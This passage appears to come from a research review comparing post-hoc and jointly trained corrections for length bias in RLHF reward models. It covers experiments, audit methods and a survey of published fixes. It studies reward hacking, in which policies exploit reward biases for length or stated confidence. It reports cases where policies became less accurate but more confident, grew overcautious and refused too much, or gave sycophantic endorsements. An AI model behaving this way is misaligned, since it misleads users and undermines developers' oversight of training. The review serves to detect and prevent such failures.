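Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline. People preferred the main expert's policy to the starting model only 54.23% of the time, a smaller margin than against ordinary PPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these two results imply that ordinary PPO would win only about 47% of comparisons with the starting model. PPO seems to have made the model slightly worse without the correction and modestly better with it.

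### Joint training with an explicit length target

*ODIN* compares policies at the same response length, which avoids some of the problems with a single win rate. It reports the best scores for each reward across a range of lengths, using PPO and the related algorithm ReMax. At the same length, policies trained on the quality head outscored the others, including those trained with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that most of these scores come from comparisons with the starting model. The only direct comparison was with a policy trained with a length penalty.

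Later attempts to reproduce the benefit had less success. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that an *ODIN* policy won 28% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 31%. Its answers averaged 206 tokens, compared with 261 for ordinary PPO, so the answers weren't compared at equal length. In a second attempt, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.19% for the *ODIN* policy, against 18.97% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward. The *ODIN* policy also did worse than its starting model, so the training run may have failed.

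Bu and colleagues had more success when they kept the length head and gave it a weight that depends on the prompt. This reward can still favor a long answer when the prompt needs one. The resulting policy won 37% of its comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens. This suggests that their *ODIN* policy did worse partly because *ODIN* removed a useful preference for length.

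Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM with a wider range of optimizers: best-of-N, DPO, a DPO variant called SimPO, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the length-controlled win rate rose and answers became shorter in all seven settings. After DPO, scores also rose on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions. The IFEval gain is reassuring because it doesn't depend on a judge's view of length, but Zhao and colleagues don't report uncertainty for these results.

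DIR, which removes length information from the reward model's hidden states, also produced better policies than an uncorrected reward in Li and colleagues' test on nine benchmarks. Lamparth and colleagues object that such results don't show whether the policies improved because bias was removed or because the reward model got better in general. This may not matter to a developer, but it makes the gain weaker evidence that length was the problem.

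### Best-of-64 with calibrated scores

Lamparth and colleagues tested LOWESS calibration under best-of-N selection, using the same five reward models that Fein and colleagues used to test pooled curves. Each reward model chose one of 64 answers that a small Llama model had written. This is fairly mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 3.2.

Calibration nearly removed the correlation between reward and length across the pooled AlpacaEval answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter ones higher after calibration. On GSM8K, all five calibrated reward models tended to score longer answers higher.

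The table shows how these biases affected the selected answers. The AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates against answers chosen with the original scores, so 50% means no change. The other method removes a verbosity direction from the reward model's hidden state.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, LOWESS | AlpacaEval, direction removed | GSM8K accuracy, original | GSM8K, LOWESS | GSM8K, direction removed |
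|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Calibration made little difference on AlpacaEval, with two small gains, two small losses and one result near 50%. Its largest effect on mathematics was a 3.6-point loss for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing the direction did better on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models, but worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

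The within-prompt correlation doesn't predict which reward models calibration will harm, so a developer would have to check the selected answers directly. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers on AlpacaEval, yet it had the largest gain. On GSM8K, calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-8B almost as strong a preference for long answers as AllenAI-Llama-8B, but its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

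Pooling different prompts is a likely cause of these losses. An outdated curve is not, because the same model wrote the answers used for fitting and for selection. Lamparth and colleagues applied the correction at full strength without tuning it, so a weaker correction or a curve fitted within prompts might have avoided some of the losses.

### A length penalty under GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for bias substitution during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

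They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The confidence ranking in the table is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than an incorrect one.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
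|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence ranking | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers but became less accurate and more confident on TriviaQA. Training without a penalty caused neither problem. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution. Other research has found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. Hedging also takes extra words, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to leave it out.

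The experiment shows the harm more clearly than the cause. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, and 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They also didn't measure whether the policy refused more questions, though they consider this an unlikely explanation. The accuracy loss varied a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 at the larger penalty.

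The 8-point penalty was also very strong, at least sixteen times the usual one. The usual coefficient of 0.001 per character takes off about 0.4 to 0.5 points per 100 tokens. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit may have limited this increase. The 4-point penalty brought the average length slightly below its starting value, with small and uncertain changes in accuracy and confidence. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than the original model's.

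Lamparth and colleagues expected that a length correction might also increase sycophancy. They analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Abandoning a correct answer is a different form of sycophancy from endorsing bad behavior, so this result doesn't rule out an increase in endorsement.

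A penalized policy can also find other ways to exploit the reward. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained three language models using PPO with a fixed length penalty. The win rate still declined late in training, and the policies became overly cautious and refused too much. Miao and colleagues give examples of this overcaution but don't measure whether the penalty made it worse.

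### Comparing the two approaches

None of these experiments uses the same optimizer to train one policy on rewards corrected with a fitted length curve and another on rewards from a jointly trained model. The closest comparisons use a fixed length penalty, the crudest post-hoc adjustment. In Li and colleagues' nine-benchmark test, both the product of experts and DIR beat that penalty. *ODIN* also did better than a length penalty.

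The two approaches could in principle be ranked by comparing each with the penalty, but the results for fitted curves are inconsistent. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, calibration with a fitted curve beat the penalty on length-controlled win rate by about 2 points, both for Llama with GRM and for Gemma with FsfairX. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, it lost by 0.4 to 4.7 points. Li and colleagues' test also used different scores, policies and reward models, so such a ranking would mean little.

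The effect on length is easier to compare. In Shen and colleagues' six comparisons, the main expert removed between 51% and 70% of the length that ordinary PPO had added. In the eight DPO experiments with LOWESS, calibration removed between 33% and 123% of the added length. A figure above 100% means that answers ended up shorter than before training. LOWESS calibration can therefore remove more of the added length, but the amount varies more.

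This comparison favors the fitted curve. DPO applied the curve only to the responses used to fit it, while the main expert scored new answers throughout PPO. The product of experts also has the least direct control over length of the joint methods, because its bias-only expert never receives a length target. Training a policy with PPO or GRPO on a calibrated reward, with and without refitting the curve during training, would show how much of the curve's advantage remains when the policy's answers change.

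## What can be checked from outside in each approach

Someone who receives a corrected reward model from another team may want to check what the correction removed, whether it worked on existing responses, and whether it still works once a policy is trained to maximize the reward. Post-hoc adjustment makes the first check easy. Joint training can make it almost as easy if developers keep what they usually discard. Neither approach has an advantage on the last check, because scores on a fixed set of responses can't establish how a trained policy will behave.

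### What post-hoc adjustment leaves to inspect

With Huang and colleagues' calibration, an outsider can inspect the original scores, the fitted curve and the corrected margin for each pair. The sign of the margin gives the new preference. Anyone with the scores and lengths can refit the curve and get the same margins. They can also estimate the curve's uncertainty by refitting it on random samples of prompts and measuring how much it changes. If a steep rise beyond 3,000 characters disappears in half of the samples, for example, that part of the curve is unreliable.

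The most useful item is the list of pairs whose preference the correction reversed. Leaving ties aside, either the old or the new preference is right in each of these pairs. If the correction reverses a fraction f of all pairs, and people agree with the new preference in a share p of the reversed ones, accuracy changes by

$$f\,(2p - 1)$$

If the correction reverses the ranking of 8% of pairs, and human labels agree with the new order in a share p = 60% of those, accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy changes only on the reversed pairs, so an auditor needs human labels only for those, and 200 of them are enough to estimate p to within about 7 points. If p is below one half, the correction is removing more quality than bias.

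Post-hoc adjustment is also reversible. Adding the curve back restores the original scores, and a developer can apply the correction at half strength or only to some kinds of prompts. Restoring the scores doesn't undo the effects on a policy that has already learned from the corrected reward.

Fein and colleagues' method removes a verbosity direction from the hidden state. This also amounts to a subtraction from each score, so it leaves a similar record. But the direction is a long list of numbers, and errors in it are much harder to see than errors in a curve.

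### How to make joint training auditable

Joint training produces a main expert whose weights differ from those of an ordinary reward model, but nobody can tell how just by reading the weights. Examining the bias component would reveal more, but developers normally discard it. The bias component may also have learned more than length. Lamparth and colleagues point to HEX, a 2019 method that removes a learned texture representation. That representation also captured some meaning, so removing it lowered accuracy.

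A developer can test whether the bias component has learned more than length by saving it and scoring pairs of responses with equal length. If it has learned only length, it will pick the preferred response about half the time. If it does clearly better, it has learned something about quality that the main expert may now lack. Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert would probably fail this test, since it was almost as accurate as an ordinary reward model. The length output in *ODIN* also needs testing because it takes the whole response as input. FiMi-RM's curve will pass because its only input is the number of tokens.

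The developer could also train a second reward model with the same data and starting weights but no bias component. The difference between its margin and the main expert's margin shows how joint training changed each comparison. An auditor can plot these differences against length and read the pairs whose preference reversed, much as with post-hoc adjustment. However, two training runs can also differ by chance. The developer would need to train several uncorrected models to estimate how many preferences would have changed anyway, which multiplies the compute needed for training.

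### What interpretability research can add

A sparse autoencoder represents a model's hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any given response. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognizable concept, so an auditor may be able to see which concepts affect a score.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses an autoencoder to study reward models whose preferences change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. One test adds a warning to the better answer that it may be harmful, and an assurance to the worse one that it is safe. A small classifier detected the resulting reversals much more reliably from the autoencoder's features than from the raw hidden states, where the difference was almost invisible. The paper also corrects the scores by suppressing the features that these wording changes activate most.

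Finding the autoencoder features that differ between original and altered responses could help an auditor learn whether a jointly trained reward model still uses length or has started to rely on something else. But someone has to think of the alteration first. Joint training also changes the hidden states, so an autoencoder trained on the uncorrected version of the model may not describe the corrected version well. Regression adjustment avoids this problem because it subtracts a curve from the scores and leaves the hidden states unchanged.

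Another option is to build a reward that is easier to take apart. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, make the reward a sum of factors, each with a strength and a weight that can't be negative:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

θ is the strength of each factor in a particular response, and Φ is the factor's weight, which is the same for every response. Training pushes most of these numbers toward zero. Since no term can be negative, an equal penalty elsewhere in the sum can't mask a bonus for length. However, the factors have no labels, and a large language model computes their strengths. An auditor would still have to work out which factors vary with length and whether they also vary with useful content.

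*Patterning in Practice* traces biases back to the training data. Its main tool is susceptibility, which is how much a benchmark loss would change if a training pair counted slightly more in training. The paper estimates this by sampling many small variations of the trained weights. If the variations that fit a pair better also do better on a benchmark, giving that pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark loss.

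The paper then reweights the training pairs to improve performance on RM-Bench's Hard split at the expense of the Easy split, and retrains the reward model. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy. Accuracy on RewardBench2, which was not used to choose the weights, fell by 1.4 points.

As a side effect, the reweighting lowered accuracy on the Easy split by about 44 points for safety prompts that a model should answer. The weights showed that the method had reduced the influence of training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, which was a likely cause. An ablation confirmed that a small class of pairs accounted for most of the drop. A more detailed target that separated the subject areas raised accuracy by 10.2 points on Hard and by 1.7 points on RM-Bench overall, but the drop on RewardBench2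 grew to 4.3 points.

A length curve would not have revealed this cause. Susceptibilities could provide a similar record for joint training, though this study applied them to ordinary reward models.

### Checking the correction on existing responses

The simplest check is whether the reward still correlates with length, but the result depends on whether the auditor compares all responses together or only responses to the same prompt. In the table's invented example, which has three responses to each of two prompts, the correction fits a straight line to all six scores and subtracts it.

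| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| A | 200 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| A | 300 | 1.0 | −1.25 |
| B | 500 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 600 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 700 | 4.5 | −0.75 |

For each prompt, the shortest and longest responses start with equal scores, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is zero. The pooled correlation is 0.89 because prompt B has both longer responses and higher scores. The fitted line rises by 0.75 points per 100 words. Subtracting this line lowers the pooled correlation to zero but makes the within-prompt correlation −0.79. The longest response to each prompt now scores 1.5 points less than the shortest. With β = 1, this lowers the policy's probability of writing the longest response, relative to the shortest, by a factor of about 4.5.

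The gap between the two prompts' scores is also arbitrary, since shifting all the scores for one prompt doesn't affect the policy. If every original score for prompt B were 3.5 points lower, the pooled slope would be zero and the method would correct nothing.

An auditor should therefore report both the pooled and the within-prompt correlation, and give more weight to the within-prompt one. The policy chooses its responses but not its prompts, so it can exploit a correlation within prompts but not one that appears only when prompts are pooled. A check of the pooled correlation alone would miss an exploitable bias if only the within-prompt correlation is large. This happened for several reward models after LOWESS calibration in Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-64 test.

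Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction doubles every score, accuracy stays the same, but the policy behaves as if β had been cut in half. Removing length from a reward can change the spread of the scores, and can even increase it. Suppose the reward is half of length plus confident tone plus quality, each measured in standard deviations. Length has a correlation of −0.6 with tone and −0.4 with quality, while tone and quality are uncorrelated. The reward has a standard deviation of 1.12. Without the length term, it rises to 1.41, because length had partly offset the other two features. The policy then moves as far as it would with a β about 21% smaller. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread to find out how much of a change in behavior comes from the spread.

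### How a correction can turn out

The correction's effect on the trained policy matters most. Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimized for the original reward with one optimized for the corrected reward, using the same starting model and the same β. They check whether true reward rose or fell, and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed. A feature is spurious if it has no effect on true reward once the other features are fixed.

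| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | At least one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, quality improves but the policy also gains another bias, such as sounding more confident. This is the easiest outcome to mistake for a full success because the correction seems to have worked. The next round of training then starts with a bias that nobody has noticed.

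The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity and treat it as a separate problem because it can occur with any of the outcomes in the table.

Their definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease. A length correction that also made the policy less overconfident would count as contaminated, even though most developers would welcome the change. Reporting the direction and size of each change is more useful than reporting the label alone.

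### Why a fixed set of responses can't settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the audit distribution can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof uses an example with three normally distributed features: length, confident tone and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. In the audit distribution, the features are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Regression on this distribution gives a length coefficient of exactly 1, so the corrected reward is tone plus quality.

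We can apply both rewards to four starting policies that differ only in how length relates to tone and quality. In all four, the features have the same averages and standard deviations as in the audit distribution, and tone and quality are uncorrelated. As in the earlier example with normally distributed features, optimization changes each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β.

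In the first policy, length and quality have a correlation of −0.5. Quality has a covariance of 1 with itself, 0 with tone and −0.5 with length, so with β = 1 the original reward raises average quality by 0.5. The corrected reward no longer contains length, so it raises average quality by 1. The table gives the results for all four policies.

| Policy | Length–tone correlation | Length–quality correlation | Average tone, original → corrected reward | Average quality, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
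|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, their features and all three rewards are the same in every row, so any score computed from them, such as ranking accuracy or a length correlation, is also the same. Adding more responses or features to the benchmark doesn't change this. A fifth policy with both correlations at zero would give no effect.

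In the published version, the correlation between length and tone for policies 2 and 3 is +0.5, so tone falls after the correction. Here the correlation is negative, so tone rises, which better fits the ordinary meaning of substitution, and the proof holds for either sign.

With the corrected reward, all four policies end up with the same average tone and quality, so testing only the corrected policy can't identify the outcome either. The auditor also has to train the same starting model a second time, with the original reward, to see how it would have turned out.

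### How much this matters in practice

The theorem shows that benchmark scores can't guarantee a good outcome, because the same scores are compatible with a bad one, but the scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Accuracy helped predict which reward models would work, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

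The proof also requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy, an auditor who knows β can estimate both trained policies by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This works only if optimization doesn't move the policy very far. In the example above with β = 0.5, a few high-scoring responses would get almost all the weight, and 10,000 responses would be only as informative as about three equally weighted ones.

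### What evidence would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an auditor who has responses from both optimized policies, the true rewards of those responses and a list of the spurious features can always determine the outcome. The proof is almost immediate because the outcomes are defined by changes in averages, which the auditor can calculate from this information. The same test works for DPO and joint training because it doesn't depend on how the developer produced the second policy.

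The hard part is getting those inputs, because nobody has the true reward. An auditor needs a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the result. In the GRPO experiment with a length penalty, accuracy fell on TriviaQA but not on MMLU, so an auditor who used only MMLU would have missed the harm.

Real measurements are also noisy, so the auditor has to decide how large a change must be to count. Lamparth and colleagues use statistical significance by default and don't correct for testing several features, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten independent features and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With a large enough sample, even trivial changes become significant, so almost no correction counts as a clean success. They suggest a minimum effect size as an alternative, which would avoid this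 problem.

Comparing averages can miss some changes. Suppose a policy used to state 80% confidence in every answer, and now states 100% for half of its answers and 60% for the rest. The average is still 80%, but the policy now states full confidence in some answers that may be wrong.

The list of features is a bigger limitation, because a correction can pass the test for every listed feature and still increase an unlisted one. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of the Skywork reward model used in their GRPO experiment. It found ten attributes that the reward model favored but an AI judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from named officials. Few auditors would have thought to count triple spaces. After such a test, a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

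### A checklist for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues turn these results into recommendations for anyone who publishes a correction:

1. **Test a policy.** Use the original and corrected rewards for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run with the same starting model. Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
2. **Track other features.** Report changes in at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
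3. **Report the spread of the scores.** Give the standard deviation of the reward before and after the correction.
4. **Use more than one starting model.** Repeat the test with at least two models from different families.
5. **Check within prompts.** Use a version of the correction that doesn't change when every score for a prompt shifts by the same amount.
6. **Fit the correction on different data.** Compare the results from at least two audit distributions, such as one labeled by people and one labeled by AI.
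7. **Try weaker corrections if quality doesn't improve.** If a partial correction beats the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information.

The last test is less conclusive than it seems. In the linear example, the change in quality is proportional to the strength of the correction, so a weaker version of a harmful correction is also harmful. Both versions harm policy 4, even though length has no effect on true reward, because the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had raised quality indirectly.

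Several of these steps take less compute with post-hoc adjustment, because changing its strength or the data it is fitted to doesn't require training a new reward model. Both approaches still require new policies, and producing them takes the most compute unless the developer uses best-of-N selection.

### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting, counting new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. Twelve report improvements in trained policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy.

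The table shows how the survey classifies the main methods compared here.

| Method | Approach | Effect on policy quality | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' LOWESS calibration | Post-hoc | Gains in the original paper; losses for two of five reward models in a new test | Overcorrection or harmful substitution in those two cases |
| Fein and colleagues' direction removal | Post-hoc | Gains for four of five reward models, a loss for one | Overcorrection or harmful substitution in that case |
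| Shen and colleagues' product of experts | Joint | Gain | Success not established |
| *ODIN* | Joint | Gain | Success not established |
| FiMi-RM | Joint | Gain | Success not established |
| DIR | Joint | Not isolated | Undetermined |
| *Patterning in Practice* | Reweighted training data | Not measured | Undetermined |

The survey's results don't show whether the two post-hoc methods overcorrected or caused harmful substitution, because nobody measured the other features. The losses in the best-of-64 test were also small, at most 3.8 points below an even win rate. Since length-controlled win rates can still change with length, these losses are fairly weak evidence of failure.

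None of the surveyed works measured the trained policy's confidence. This is the most important gap, because confidence rose in the GRPO experiment. A few works did report measures other than quality. Srivastava et al. (2026), for example, reports that its correction raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points, a small increase that readers could not otherwise have weighed.

All the failures recorded in the table are of post-hoc methods, but this is weak evidence that joint training is safer, because it is easier to find faults in a correction that anyone can rerun. Lamparth and colleagues retested only the two post-hoc methods, which they could apply to existing reward models without retraining them. Other teams trained their own versions of *ODIN* and got poor results, but the survey didn't count these as failures of the method, partly because one of the training runs may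 itself have gone wrong.
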